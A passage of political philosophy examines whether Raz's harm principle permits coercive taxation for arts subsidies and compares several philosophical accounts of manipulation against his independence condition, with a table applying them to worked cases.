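Raz suggested that people must be able to exercise, throughout their lives, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use. For example, they need chances to move around and to engage their imagination and affections. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community could pass this test, although it surely does not offer its members enough options for autonomy. If so, the test would also demand very little of schools. Wall also objects that people need different things. A man who has built his life around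 a family farm may lose control of his life when cheaper competitors ruin him, even if there are plenty of jobs in town. For him, farming is what Wall calls a vital option, one that a person needs to continue the life they have chosen.

Keeping every vital option alive would burden other people too much and might stop society from changing. Wall therefore considers defining a society's options as adequate when each member has the best set compatible with everyone else's fair claims. But the farmer could have "adequate" options by this definition and still lack the ones he needs to live on his own terms. The threshold rules out coercion to provide options beyond an adequate set, but finding it already involves weighing one person's claims against another's.

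Proportionality limits how much coercion a harm can justify. Mill's principle needs a limit like this because, as John Gray pointed out, without one even a trivial harm to others could justify severe restrictions. A public-health proposal from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics shows how this might work. Radoilska (2009), in *Public Health Ethics and Liberalism*, describes it as an "intervention ladder" that begins with monitoring and information and ends with removing unhealthy choices altogether. Government should use the least intrusive measure that works, and move up only if the expected benefits still outweigh the interference and the expense.

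A ladder of interventions can also make it too easy to move to more intrusive measures. The Council presumed that unhealthy choices such as smoking and binge drinking are often not free, because people make them in ignorance or under pressure from others. Radoilska, who defends a narrow harm principle, objects to treating health as a value that overrides all others. Mountaineers and overworked novelists risk their health for things they care about more. Requiring interventions to be proportionate helps only if officials give proper weight to people's reasons for taking such risks.

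The harm that coercion itself does sets a firmer limit. Edwards lists harms that the criminal law does even when it works as intended. Prison is the obvious one, but an accusation can also damage someone who is never convicted, and other people give up lawful activities for fear of breaking the law. Since officials cannot control who suffers these harms, Edwards sketches an argument that the criminal law must be justified by the harms it prevents rather than by other goods it produces, though he doesn't defend that last step. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, adds that people who avoid immorality only under compulsion can hardly develop critical judgment.

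This argument suits Raz especially well because he already weighed the autonomy that coercion takes away against the autonomy it protects. A small surcharge on an unpaid library bill would probably take less autonomy from the resident than a poor town gains from having a library. A prison sentence for the same £40 would take away far more autonomy than the money could give anyone. The argument is weaker against very mild coercion, such as the trivial fine for smoking, where Raz has to rely more on the claim that coercion is an insult regardless of how much autonomy it takes away.

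Raz's harm principle still limits government. Government may coerce people only to protect or provide abilities, options or independence that someone is entitled to and would otherwise lack, and only if this secures more autonomy than the coercion takes away. This rules out jailing people for a harmless vice or forcing music classes on adults who already have plenty of options in life. It permits far more coercion than Mill would have allowed, and a libertarian who thinks that nobody owes anyone good options will not accept it. But if the town already offers everyone an adequate range of options, the council cannot use Raz's argument from harm to justify making the resident who never reads pay for a second concert hall, however good the concerts would be.

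## Whether tax-funded subsidies are coercive

Nobody has to attend a subsidised concert, but the council pays for the concert hall with taxes, and residents who refuse to pay them can face prosecution. Someone who calls the subsidy coercive might mean one of three things, which need separate answers: that the council forces people to pay, that the subsidy presses them to choose music over something else, or that everything a government does is coercive because it can fall back on police and prisons.

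Many neutralists object to perfectionism on the grounds that state power is coercive. The philosopher Oran Moked pointed out in 2009 that this objection applies only to policies that coerce. Raz's examples of perfectionist policy included honours for artists, grants for people who start community centres, and a higher tax on hunting than on other pastimes. A neutralist who wants to exclude these policies as coercive has to show that they coerce someone.

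### The guns behind the museum

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the state's guns matter even when it keeps them out of sight, because "ultimately it is what it is on account of its guns". Moked calls this the argument from ultimate coercion and gives it little weight. Conscription and compulsory schooling coerce people, but declaring a national holiday or awarding a medal does not. A museum subsidy forces nobody to visit the museum or share its curators' taste, even if taxes fund it. Moked compares the argument with John Austin's theory that all laws are commands backed by threats. Philosophers abandoned that theory long ago, partly because it misdescribed laws such as those letting people marry or make a will.

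Waldron's remark is more convincing when applied to requests from powerful people. If a manager invites the staff to join the office choir, some may sing only because they fear the consequences of refusing, even if the manager never thought of punishing anyone. Citizens might follow official advice for the same reason. Moked treats this as foul play by particular governments, and asks us to judge perfectionism by a state that never uses "any guns it has not previously shown". That is fair in principle, but subsidies can create this kind of fear. A theatre that gets half its income from a ministry has good reason to listen to the minister's complaints about its plays.

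### When a tax closes an option

Waldron also argues more directly that a tax coerces people by making an activity more expensive, much as a robber coerces you by threatening to kill you if you keep your money. Moked replies that pressure is coercive only if it is strong enough to remove an option as a genuine choice, and a $1 tax on a $10 activity plainly isn't that strong.

Moked leaves open how much pressure is too much. Suppose an evening at the slot machines costs £10 before tax. If the council adds £1, nearly every player can carry on as before. If it adds £30, a well-paid player can still go most weeks, but a player with £45 a week left after bills would have to spend almost all of it on one evening. A £2,000 tax would in effect ban the machines for almost everyone. There is no single rate at which the tax becomes coercive, because it prices out poorer players while it is still only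 a nuisance to richer ones. Raz's test, whether the threat justifies or excuses giving in, is less help here, because giving up slot machines needs no excuse and even the £1 tax might justify it.

High prices alone do not coerce anyone. Most people cannot afford a yacht, but nobody has coerced them. For Raz, as Burra explains, only deliberate interference always invades autonomy. If a shortage of parts made slot machines ruinously expensive, players would be unlucky but not coerced. But if the council set the tax at £2,000 to get rid of the machines, it would be coercing the players, and on Raz's principle it would have to show that this prevented harm.

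A subsidy for table tennis leaves the slot machines at their old price, so it normally counts as an offer and not a threat. But Alexander (2017) shows in *Brettschneider and 'democratic persuasion'* that this depends on the baseline. He discusses Bob Jones University, an American college that banned interracial dating and lost its tax exemption. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider sees this as the government withholding a subsidy, but the university could call it a penalty. Alexander argues that if the baseline were the worst treatment the government could lawfully give everyone, the government could tax the groups it disliked at 95 per cent, tax nobody else, and say that it was merely subsidising the others. Moked's test avoids this problem because a tax that high can close an option, whatever the government calls it.

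### The taxpayer's complaint

None of this answers the resident who never reads, whom the council makes pay for libraries whether or not anyone feels pressure to use them. Alexander raises the same objection to Brettschneider, who wants the state to promote liberal ideas through speech and subsidies because he thinks these methods are not coercive. Alexander argues that the state takes the money by force, leaving its opponents with less to spend on their own ideas. Parents who reject the public schools' curriculum, for example, must pay for those schools and then find the money for their own. Alexander grants that this is less direct than punishing people for their views, but insists it is still coercion.

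Some philosophers avoid the problem by using an example in which taxes don't fund the subsidy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Wall supposes that a voluntary state lottery pays for it. Moked thinks this is too easy as a general reply, since governments pay for most of what they do with taxes. A lottery would also be an odd choice for a perfectionist who thinks gambling is a waste of life.

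A more useful question is how much coercion the subsidy adds. A neutral state collects taxes too, and the resident is no freer if the £40 goes on street lights instead of libraries. Mang (2013) argues in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* that funding the arts only adds one more purpose to a huge pool of money the state already collects for other reasons. That is true if the budget is fixed. But if the town could close its libraries and cut everyone's bill by £40, it is taking that £40 for the sake of the libraries and owes the resident a justification.

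### Gaus's demand for justification

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus set a very high standard for such justifications. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), Gaus held that respect for people as free and equal requires the state to justify its coercive laws to every member of the public. Mang sets out the case that Gaus built on this idea against perfectionism, which runs roughly as follows:

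1. Free and equal people are not under one another's moral authority.
2. It is therefore wrong to coerce them without a justification that holds from their own point of view.
3. All use of political power is coercive, and this includes spending tax money on museums.
4. A policy is therefore justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it.
5. Such citizens rank values differently, so almost no perfectionist policy gives all of them a conclusive reason.
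6. Almost all perfectionist policies are therefore unjustified.

In Gaus's example, everyone may agree that health is good, but some reflective smokers think the pleasure of smoking is worth the risk, so they have no conclusive reason to accept a policy against it. The argument applies to museum subsidies as long as the state forces somebody to pay for them, even if visitors are under no pressure.

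In his later work, Gaus let citizens accept the same law for different reasons, as Mang (2015) explains in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*. A choirmaster might support a concert hall for the music and a hotel owner for the visitors. This makes agreement easier, but one reflective citizen without sufficient reason to pay can still defeat the policy, so Mang thinks this version also rules out perfectionism almost always.

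Gaus argued that a state can make a threat without wanting it to work. He was answering a possible objection that an ordinary tax is not coercive, because the state wants people to go on earning and paying. His example was from 1918, when Germany threatened the neutral Netherlands unless it could ship materials across Dutch territory. Many observers believed that Germany hoped the Dutch would refuse and enter the war, which would mean that it did not want its threat to work.

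A better objection is that low taxes involve coercion too. Bou-Habib (2016) develops it in *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, using an argument from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose one person owns a town house and a country house while another is homeless. If the state transfers the town house to the homeless person, it has to threaten the owner with punishment for refusing to hand it over, and the homeless person with punishment for seizing the country house. If the state leaves both houses with the owner, it has to threaten the homeless person twice, once for each house. The state coerces people either way, so we cannot assume that it coerces less whenever it taxes less.

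Gaus could reply that property rights come first. They give people authority over part of their lives, much as they have authority over their own kidneys, and the state coerces people when it takes their property but not when it protects it. Bou-Habib answers that this doesn't settle how much property people have a right to. A more generous tax system also gives people this kind of authority, including some who would otherwise have very little. We can call the tax an invasion of property only if we have already decided that the money belonged wholly to the taxpayer.

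Bou-Habib's argument shows that Gaus cannot just assume that the untaxed position is the one without coercion. The resident may still have a complaint, because the council threatens this particular person with punishment. The argument also supports some subsidies more than others, because Bou-Habib thinks it matters more when the state blocks someone who has few valuable options. Losing the right to use a city's buses, for example, is much worse for a person who cannot afford a car. This favours taxing well-off people to open a library in a poor town, but it counts against making poor households pay for an opera house that mainly well-off people will use.

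### Mang's defence of indirect coercion

Mang accepts that taxes are coercive but thinks the kind of coercion matters. He imagines John, an adult for whom art really has no value, although it is valuable for most people. In one case, the state makes John attend art classes five times a week for three years and imprisons him if he refuses. In the other, it uses a small part of his taxes for museums and voluntary art classes, and imprisons him only if he refuses to pay. Mang calls the compulsory course direct coercion and the tax indirect coercion, because the tax does not threaten John's pursuit of his own idea of a good life.

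The difference is real, but the penalty is prison in both cases. The tax is easier to accept because it requires much less of John, who pays some money and keeps his evenings. A large enough tax would also threaten his plans, for instance by forcing him to take a second job, so indirect coercion is not always mild.

Mang thinks that indirect coercion is justified if the state uses tax money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way, and if each type of policy is of considerable and undeniable importance to public welfare. He therefore thinks we should judge the whole range of policies together, and compares them to college fees. The fees pay for job-interview workshops, which don't help students who plan to stay in academia, but they also pay for scholarships, which do. A hermit who gets nothing from the promotion of friendship might still gain from support for art and knowledge.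 Mang thinks that Finland could probably meet both conditions, but that Russia, under an authoritarian and corrupt government, could hardly do so. If a government cannot avoid treating some group seriously unfairly, he would consider giving that group a tax cut.

Mang believes this also meets Gaus's demand for conclusive reasons. He argues that the state need not rank art above other values, and that John should count other people's welfare as a strong reason to accept the tax. But that reason may not be conclusive, because John might agree that museums do other people a lot of good and still reasonably think his share of the money would do more good elsewhere. Mang's argument works better as a reason to reject Gaus's demand. A rule that lets one reflective objector block a policy of great value to almost everyone gives very little weight to everyone else.

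Raz replied that residents have a duty to help provide an adequate range of options, and that breaking this duty harms people. On this view, the council is enforcing a payment that the resident already owes, much as a court does with a debtor. Gaus would ask why the resident should accept that the debt exists. Raz denied that legitimate government needs unanimous consent, so he did not have to persuade every resident. The philosopher Joseph Chan has explored the possibility that people who disagree about whether to fund opera or football might still agree that the state should support some good pursuits, though the resident might not agree even to that.

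### Is "non-coercive" the right name?

Wall remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if all state action is coercive, "noncoercive" perfectionism must mean perfectionism that coerces only indirectly. Mang also calls tax-funded measures indirectly coercive when he is being precise, and complains that other perfectionists describe their view as non-coercive without mentioning the taxes. The difficulty remains even if some state action is not coercive, because taxes are coercive.

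The label "non-coercive" fits official advice and public honours well, because they cost very little and force nobody to do anything. For a subsidy, it describes only how the state treats the people it hopes to influence. As Mang explains in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, moderate perfectionism does not try to promote the good life by forcing citizens to live in any particular way. A subsidised concert is non-coercive in this sense, but the tax that pays for it is coercive, so "indirectly coercive" describes the whole policy more accurately. Some contemporary Kantians would object even to a subsidy that involved no coercion, because they hold that the state may act only where this is necessary to secure people's independence from one another.

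### Enough options and excellent ones

Raz's reply to the taxpayer covers only subsidies that people need for an adequate range of options, so it does not justify taxing people for a second concert hall in a lively city. It probably does not justify many arts grants in rich countries either. A national conservatoire may be all that keeps a country's violin playing at the highest level, but most people would have plenty of good options without it.

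A follower of Raz might say that the sums are too small to matter. According to Burra, Raz did not always object to coercion on the ground that it reduces people's options, since some options are too trivial to affect autonomy. If £2 of the resident's tax goes to the concert hall, the resident can buy one less sandwich. So the tax does little damage, but the harm principle also requires it to prevent some harm. Ohlstrom, in *Individuell autonomi och den aktiva staten*, distinguishes liberty from the things that give it worth, and allows non-neutral policies to affect only those things. Money is an obvious example, so a small tax for the arts might be acceptable on this view. But the state threatens to imprison people who will not pay the tax, and prison takes away liberty itself.

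Mang's conditions are less strict than Raz's, since a policy can be important to public welfare even when everyone already has enough good options. A city's first concert hall could meet them, but a second would be less likely to, because few people could call its importance undeniable.

Followers of Raz could keep the harm principle intact by paying for excellence with ticket sales, donations and perhaps a lottery. Or they could let the state use small taxes to promote goods that nobody has a right to, but then preventing harm would no longer be the only justification for coercion. Most governments already use taxes this way, and Mang observes that no liberal state has avoided perfectionist policies altogether.

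## Manipulation and the independence condition

When a council subsidises concerts, it coerces its taxpayers but not the people it hopes to attract. It could still wrong those people by manipulating them, since Raz's independence condition excludes manipulation as well as coercion. Raz wrote only a few sentences about what manipulation is, and the philosophers who have since tried to define it disagree.

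### What independence adds

Mental abilities belong to a person and options belong to the person's surroundings, but Penner explains that independence concerns the person's relation to others. The willing slave from the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law has abilities and options but no independence.

Suppose the slave is a gifted cellist. The owner orders a life of practice and performance, and the slave would have chosen exactly that life anyway. If the owner freed the slave tomorrow, the slave's days might look the same. But until then the owner decides what the slave does, and it is only luck that the slave wants the same thing. Giving the slave better options or abilities would not change that.

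Raz treats the independence that the slave lacks as part of autonomy. Dan-Cohen thinks that such slavery is an insult to dignity, which he treats as separate from autonomy. If independence is part of autonomy, a government could in principle manipulate people a little now to make them more autonomous later, and weigh the gain against the loss. If manipulation offends dignity instead, it is less obvious that a later gain in autonomy could make up for it.

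Either way, people can lose their independence even when the outcome is one they wanted. If someone tricks a friend into joining a choir the friend would have joined anyway, the friend is in a small way like the cellist.

### Raz's remarks on manipulation

Raz thought that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). He also thought that both subject one person's will to another's.

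An example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow is hard to fit into this scheme. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him because the officer has asked her to. The man has clearly perverted the officer's decision. He has not affected the psychiatrist's judgment, but he has left her no choice, and it seems natural to say that he manipulated her too. Raz's definition does not count this as manipulation, and the man did not threaten her either.

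The word "perverts" is also vague. Teachers, advertisers and friends all affect how people form preferences, and Raz does not say here which of them pervert the process. Adding that manipulation subjects one will to another does not help much, because someone who persuades a friend to join the choir with a good argument also gets the friend to do what they want. In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, Enoch argues that relations between people may matter even more to Raz's idea of autonomy than other readers have noticed. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether another person has taken charge of a decision. A salesman who waits until a customer is tired may reduce her independence, even though deciding badly from tiredness alone would not. We still need a way to distinguish taking charge of a decision from helping with it.

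### Five accounts of manipulation

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the dominant view as the claim that someone manipulates another person only if they intentionally bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. Hypnosis would be a clear case, as would subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that it is difficult to decide what counts as bypassing reason. On a strict reading, nagging and peer pressure are not manipulation, because their victims do think about what to do. But if any non-rational influence counts, then dressing smartly for a date is manipulation.

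Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. People should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should fit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will feel sorry for him and give his wishes more weight than they deserve. This is manipulation even though he tells her nothing false.

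The ideals in Noggle's account are those that the influencer accepts. Noggle compares manipulation with lying, which depends on whether speakers believe what they say. A racist who sincerely tries to make others afraid of their neighbours is therefore not manipulating them, although he may be doing something worse. For the same reason, a therapist who uses conditioning to give patients desires that match the patients' own judgment is not manipulating them.

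Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that is too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential book on informed consent, describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Most writers who discuss such pressure think it is only one form of manipulation, because some manipulators, such as Iago in *Othello*, rely on trickery. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes, with trickery producing a false belief or a misplaced emotion and pressure producing weakness of will.

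*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone manipulates people by intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions, targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them, because they thought they knew why they had acted and were wrong.

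Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, asks what the influencer fails to care about. His definition has two parts:

1. The influencer aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On this view, manipulators would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons at all. Klenk first called this carelessness, but the word suggested that manipulators are sloppy, and many plan with great care. Klenk (2024) therefore calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

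### Four cases

Applying all five accounts to the same cases makes their differences easier to see. In the guilt trip, a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel that way. She cancels the trip. In the flattering seller, a case from Klenk, a seller tells a customer to imagine what their colleagues would think of seeing them in that car.

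As an example of an announced default, suppose a council enrols every adult in a weekly music class. It writes to tell them, explains that many will stay enrolled only because they never get round to leaving, and encloses an opt-out form. As an example of a frightening warning, suppose a health ministry prints a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets, and the photograph accurately shows what smoking often does.

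| Account | Guilt trip | Flattering seller | Announced default | Frightening warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose reading | Only on the loose reading | Yes, for people who never get round to deciding | Only on the loose reading |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle) | No, because Mike thinks the guilt is fitting | Yes, if the seller thinks the colleagues' opinion is beside the point | No, if the council thinks people have most reason to attend | No, if the ministry thinks the fear fits the danger |
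| Non-coercive pressure | Yes | No, unless it is awkward to refuse | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, because Janice can see what Mike is doing | Yes, unless the customer notices | No | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, if the seller would say anything that worked | Yes, if the council chose it only because it works | Only if the ministry chose the picture just because it cuts sales |

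The accounts disagree most about the guilt trip. It is a standard example of manipulative pressure, and Klenk also classes it as manipulation, but it is neither hidden nor, by Noggle's standard, insincere. This is awkward for Noggle, because Janice's position would be the same if Mike secretly thought she had nothing to feel guilty about. Klenk's verdict is also open to question, since the fear Mike describes may be a reason for Janice to stay home.

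The default is also difficult because, although the letter gives people reasons to attend, the enrolment keeps them in the class whether or not they find those reasons convincing. Klenk thinks officials who use such methods because they are more effective than explanation are acting manipulatively, even if they care about people's good. Noggle's verdict would change if the council expected many people to decide they would rather stay at home and then forget to return the form, because the council would then be relying on people to act against their own judgment.

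None of these accounts was written to explain Raz, and some fit him better than others. Raz's claim that manipulation perverts how people decide is about the person deciding, whereas Klenk's account is about the influencer and, as he says, does not tell us what it is to be manipulated. Klenk borrows Gorin's example of a politician who uses sound arguments only because they are the best way to win votes, and he counts her as a manipulator. She may be one, but a voter who considers her arguments and finds them convincing has decided well, and it is hard to see how she has violated that voter's independence.

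The philosopher Massimo Renzo's view is closer to Raz's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, to make them fall short. The victims still use their reason, but the manipulator uses it for their own ends. This account covers both the distorted decision and the subjection of one will to another. It does not settle every case, because there are several ideas of what people have reason to do. Mike and Janice, for example, presumably disagree about how much weight Mike's fear deserves.

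### Intention

Raz's idea that manipulation subjects one will to another suggests that manipulation requires a second will. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that this matters to autonomy. Everyone's decisions depend on their past, their surroundings and things they do not know, and we still think people can govern themselves. The explorer Martin Frobisher sailed to collect gold and brought back worthless rock, but we would still say he was in charge of his expeditions. Buss argues that if ordinary ignorance leaves people autonomous, so does ignorance that someone else has arranged.

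Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, answers with two patients who each agree to an operation without knowing its risks. The first patient's procedure is so new that nobody knows the risks, while the second patient's doctor has withheld them to get consent. Both patients know equally little, but only the second patient's doctor has imposed their will on the patient. The reply is convincing and supports Raz, because the patients differ only in their relation to another person.

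However, someone can manipulate people without setting out to lead them astray. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for the manipulator to want people to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan never consciously intends this, but it seems plausible that she is manipulating them.

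Software raises the same problem. A company might let a program try out different screens and notifications and keep whichever ones hold people's attention longest. The program could then use tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though nobody did. Klenk therefore defines manipulation by function instead of intention. A system can manipulate people if its function is to affect them and no part of how it selects its methods has the function of revealing reasons. Others trace the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care. That explanation suits Raz better, because it identifies somebody whose will the users are serving. If no person or organisation is behind the influence, it may still distort people's decisions, but it is closer to bad luck than to a loss of independence.

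### Secrecy

Hidden influence clearly threatens independence, since people cannot resist what they don't know about. But Klenk gives several examples of open manipulation. In one, which he takes from Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding why. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers, and she loses the promotion.

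Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden manipulation. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take this into account like any other consideration. This seems right about the flattering seller, since a customer who recognises the flattery can discount it. Awareness does not help the alcoholic, who knows what her colleague is doing and still cannot resist.

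Klenk also objects that if influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, whether the seller has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Customers might then seem to have a duty to be more alert, and governments might prefer educating the public to regulating the people who exploit it. The objection is less serious if we distinguish acting manipulatively from succeeding. The seller acts manipulatively towards every customer, but violates a customer's independence only if the customer falls for it.

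Secrecy is good evidence of manipulation. If an influence would stop working as soon as people understood it, it probably does not work by giving them good reasons. But manipulation does not require secrecy, because some influences that do not work by giving good reasons still affect people who understand them perfectly.

### Benevolent manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Tonya, who has decided after proper thought to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Most people would probably forgive him, and he may well have made her more autonomous overall. But it would have been better if he had found another way to help, which suggests something was wrong with the tactic even though it did her good.

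Raz can explain this. The cellist's owner also commands only worthwhile things, yet the cellist is not independent, so a good result does not restore independence. Renzo adds that manipulating people for their own good still imposes an end on them, that of achieving their goals. Irving took away some of Tonya's independence for a while, but what he protected was worth more. A government could give the same defence, but it would need to show that people had made the decision it was protecting, as Tonya had, and that it could not have reasoned with them instead.

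On Noggle's account, Irving might not be manipulating Tonya if he is only trying to make her desires match her own considered judgment. That is attractive in her case, but as a general test it gives too much weight to sincerity. A slave owner may sincerely believe that every order is for the slave's good. Noggle's test is a fair way to decide whether to call someone a manipulator, but whether the other person remains independent depends on more than the influencer's sincerity.

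Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is usually wrong. Shlomo Cohen counts as manipulation many of the small ways people put one another at ease, and thinks social life would be much harder without them. If he is right to use the word so broadly, Raz's claim that manipulation has come by convention to express contempt is hard to believe. The claim is more plausible if limited to cases where one person exploits another's weakness or deceives them about something important.

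### Dropping the label

Blumenthal-Barby would stop using the word "manipulation" in medical ethics. Faden, Beauchamp and King's definition covers a professor who offers students extra credit for attending a lecture, and someone who compliments their partner after a hard day. A category this wide tells us little about right and wrong. She replaces it with more descriptive terms. Reason-bypassing influence, such as defaults and framing, works around people's reasoning, often without their knowledge. Reason-countering influence works on their feelings or desires, and they are often well aware of it.

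Neither kind is wrong in itself. To judge a particular influence, Blumenthal-Barby asks how it affects the person's autonomy:

- Does it significantly block or burden the person's options?
- Does the person know that someone is influencing them, and how?
- How do they feel about this kind of influence in this context, or how would they feel if they knew?

She also asks about the relationship between the two people:

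- What could the person reasonably expect from someone in the influencer's position?
- What does the influencer owe them, and does this include helping them to decide for themselves?
- Would the influence damage the relationship by implying that the person is stupid, weak or inferior?

The same method can be harmless in one relationship and objectionable in another. Few people mind when a shopkeeper arranges a display to draw attention to expensive goods. They might well mind if a doctor presented a cancer risk in whichever way was most likely to make them take a drug, or if the government pumped the smell of fruit through bus vents to make passengers eat better. Blumenthal-Barby also imagines two doctors who show a patient the same vivid video of what could happen without surgery. One thinks the video is the best way to convey the danger, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot who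 could not follow an explanation. If the patient senses these attitudes, only the second doctor damages the relationship.

Blumenthal-Barby thinks graphic cigarette warnings are probably acceptable, because most people would approve of them and protecting public health is part of the regulator's job. But she admits that autonomy belongs to individuals, so majority approval doesn't show that the warnings respect the autonomy of a smoker who objects. Whether people object can also depend on how we describe the influence. In the same conversation, a surgeon could quote survival rates instead of death rates both to make patients more likely to consent and to avoid frightening them about an operation that suits their own goals. Patients might object if they learned only of the first aim, but not if they learned only of the second.

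Expectations are also a weak safeguard. People expect advertisers to play on their feelings, partly because advertisers have long done so. If governments did the same for long enough, people would come to expect it of them too, but that would not make it respectful. Blumenthal-Barby's word "reasonably" has to exclude such expectations, so we still need some idea of how a government ought to treat its citizens.

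Barnhill gives similar advice about online influence. In Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she would ask what worries people when they call something manipulative, and whether that feature really is a problem. A follower of Raz still needs the concept of manipulation, because the independence condition refers to it, but can apply the condition without first agreeing on a definition.

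### Tests for manipulation

The following questions draw on all five accounts and on Blumenthal-Barby's proposal:

1. **Source.** Is some person or organisation trying to affect the decision, or letting a system do so by whatever means work?
2. **Reasons.** Does the influence help people to notice and weigh reasons they actually have, or does it rely on false beliefs, inertia, misplaced emotion or weakness of will?
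3. **Openness.** Could people easily find out how the influence works, and could they resist it if they did?
4. **Pressure.** What would it cost them to refuse, including in guilt, disapproval and effort?
5. **Relationship.** Would they accept this influence from this source if they understood it, and does the source owe them something better?

If the influence has no source, nobody has violated anyone's independence. If it has one, the questions about reasons and pressure matter most. An influence that distorts people's judgment or wears down their resistance is manipulative even if it is open, while a hidden one that did neither would be much less worrying. The answers about openness and relationship help show how serious a violation is. The questions don't cover whether the influence does people good, because that bears on whether the manipulation was justified, not on whether it happened.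 Janice might have had a miserable time in New York, but Mike still manipulated her by making her feel guilty until she cancelled.

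## Whether subsidies manipulate or insult the people they help

Waldron argued in 1989 that governments manipulate people when they change the price of an activity to influence who takes it up. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who defends Rawls's kind of neutrality, later turned a similar charge into a dilemma for Raz. Both also thought that subsidies can insult the people they are meant to help. By most accounts of manipulation, though, a subsidised theatre ticket does not seem manipulative, because everyone can see the price and nobody has to feel guilty, frightened or confused to find it attractive.

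### Waldron's charge and Moked's replies

Waldron thought people should choose activities on their merits. Someone deciding whether to see a play should ask whether it is likely to be funny or moving, and a council that subsidizes tickets adds a reason unrelated to the play's merits. Moked reports in *Perfectionism, Economic (Dis)incentives, and Political Coercion* (2009) that Waldron believed subsidies give people "a misleading and distorted picture of the real costs and benefits" of an activity.

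Moked replies that an incentive can work without misleading anyone, and that Waldron fails to distinguish an activity's merits from its costs. A person who pays £12 for a ticket instead of £20 is not misled about the play. They might wrongly think that £12 covers the cost of staging it, but the council could correct this by printing the full price on the ticket.

People can also manipulate others without deceiving them, by exploiting a weakness. Moked suggests two ways of doing this, and a modest discount does neither. One is to offer something that most people could refuse but this person cannot, because of something unusual about them. A theatre that used free drinks to attract recovering alcoholics would be doing this. The other is to offer something that anyone would find very hard, but not impossible, to refuse. A council that offered a month's wages for attending a play might be doing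 that.

Waldron's more basic worry is that incentives make people choose for the wrong reasons, even if nobody deceives or exploits them. Moked imagines a composer deciding between writing concert music and recording advertising jingles. Concert music is more valuable and fulfilling, and the state offers generous grants for it, but jingles pay extremely well. If she ought to decide on the merits alone, the grant and the advertisers' money are both distractions. Neutralists need a reason to forbid the state in particular from offering incentives, and this objection doesn't provide one.

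Raz himself replied that few activities have merits independent of social conditions. Moked finds this too strong, since a composer can obviously distinguish the quality of the music from the fee. But he thinks nobody can divide fees into natural and artificial ones, because advertisers' rates are no more natural than grants.

A subsidy can even help people choose on the merits. If the composer wants to write a string quartet but has to write jingles to pay her rent, a grant lets her think about the music. Someone with no strong feelings about the theatre may see a cheap play on a whim and go back because they enjoyed it. The difficult case is the person who does not want to go at all. Moked concedes that, if wrong motives are troubling enough, governments should keep incentives small enough to influence the eager and the indifferent but not the resistant.

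This concession does little to weaken the case for subsidies. Kulenović (2014), in *Defending Perfectionism*, mentions friends who think jazz is just noise and would not come to a concert even when it was free. The concession does more to weaken the case for taxes on disfavoured activities, such as Raz's higher tax on hunting, because the people who would pay are the ones who want to hunt. A tax too low to deter keen hunters would mainly deter people who hardly cared about hunting.

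### Quong's dilemma

In an interview with Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong gives an example that shows why Raz cannot simply drop the ban on manipulation. Suppose a government could hypnotise people so that they never considered watching a Michael Bay film. It would not have to jail anyone, so people would keep all their good options, and Raz's argument about the side effects of criminal penalties would not apply. A follower of Raz could still reject the hypnosis because it violates independence. But Quong thinks a consistent concern for independence also rules out many subsidies.

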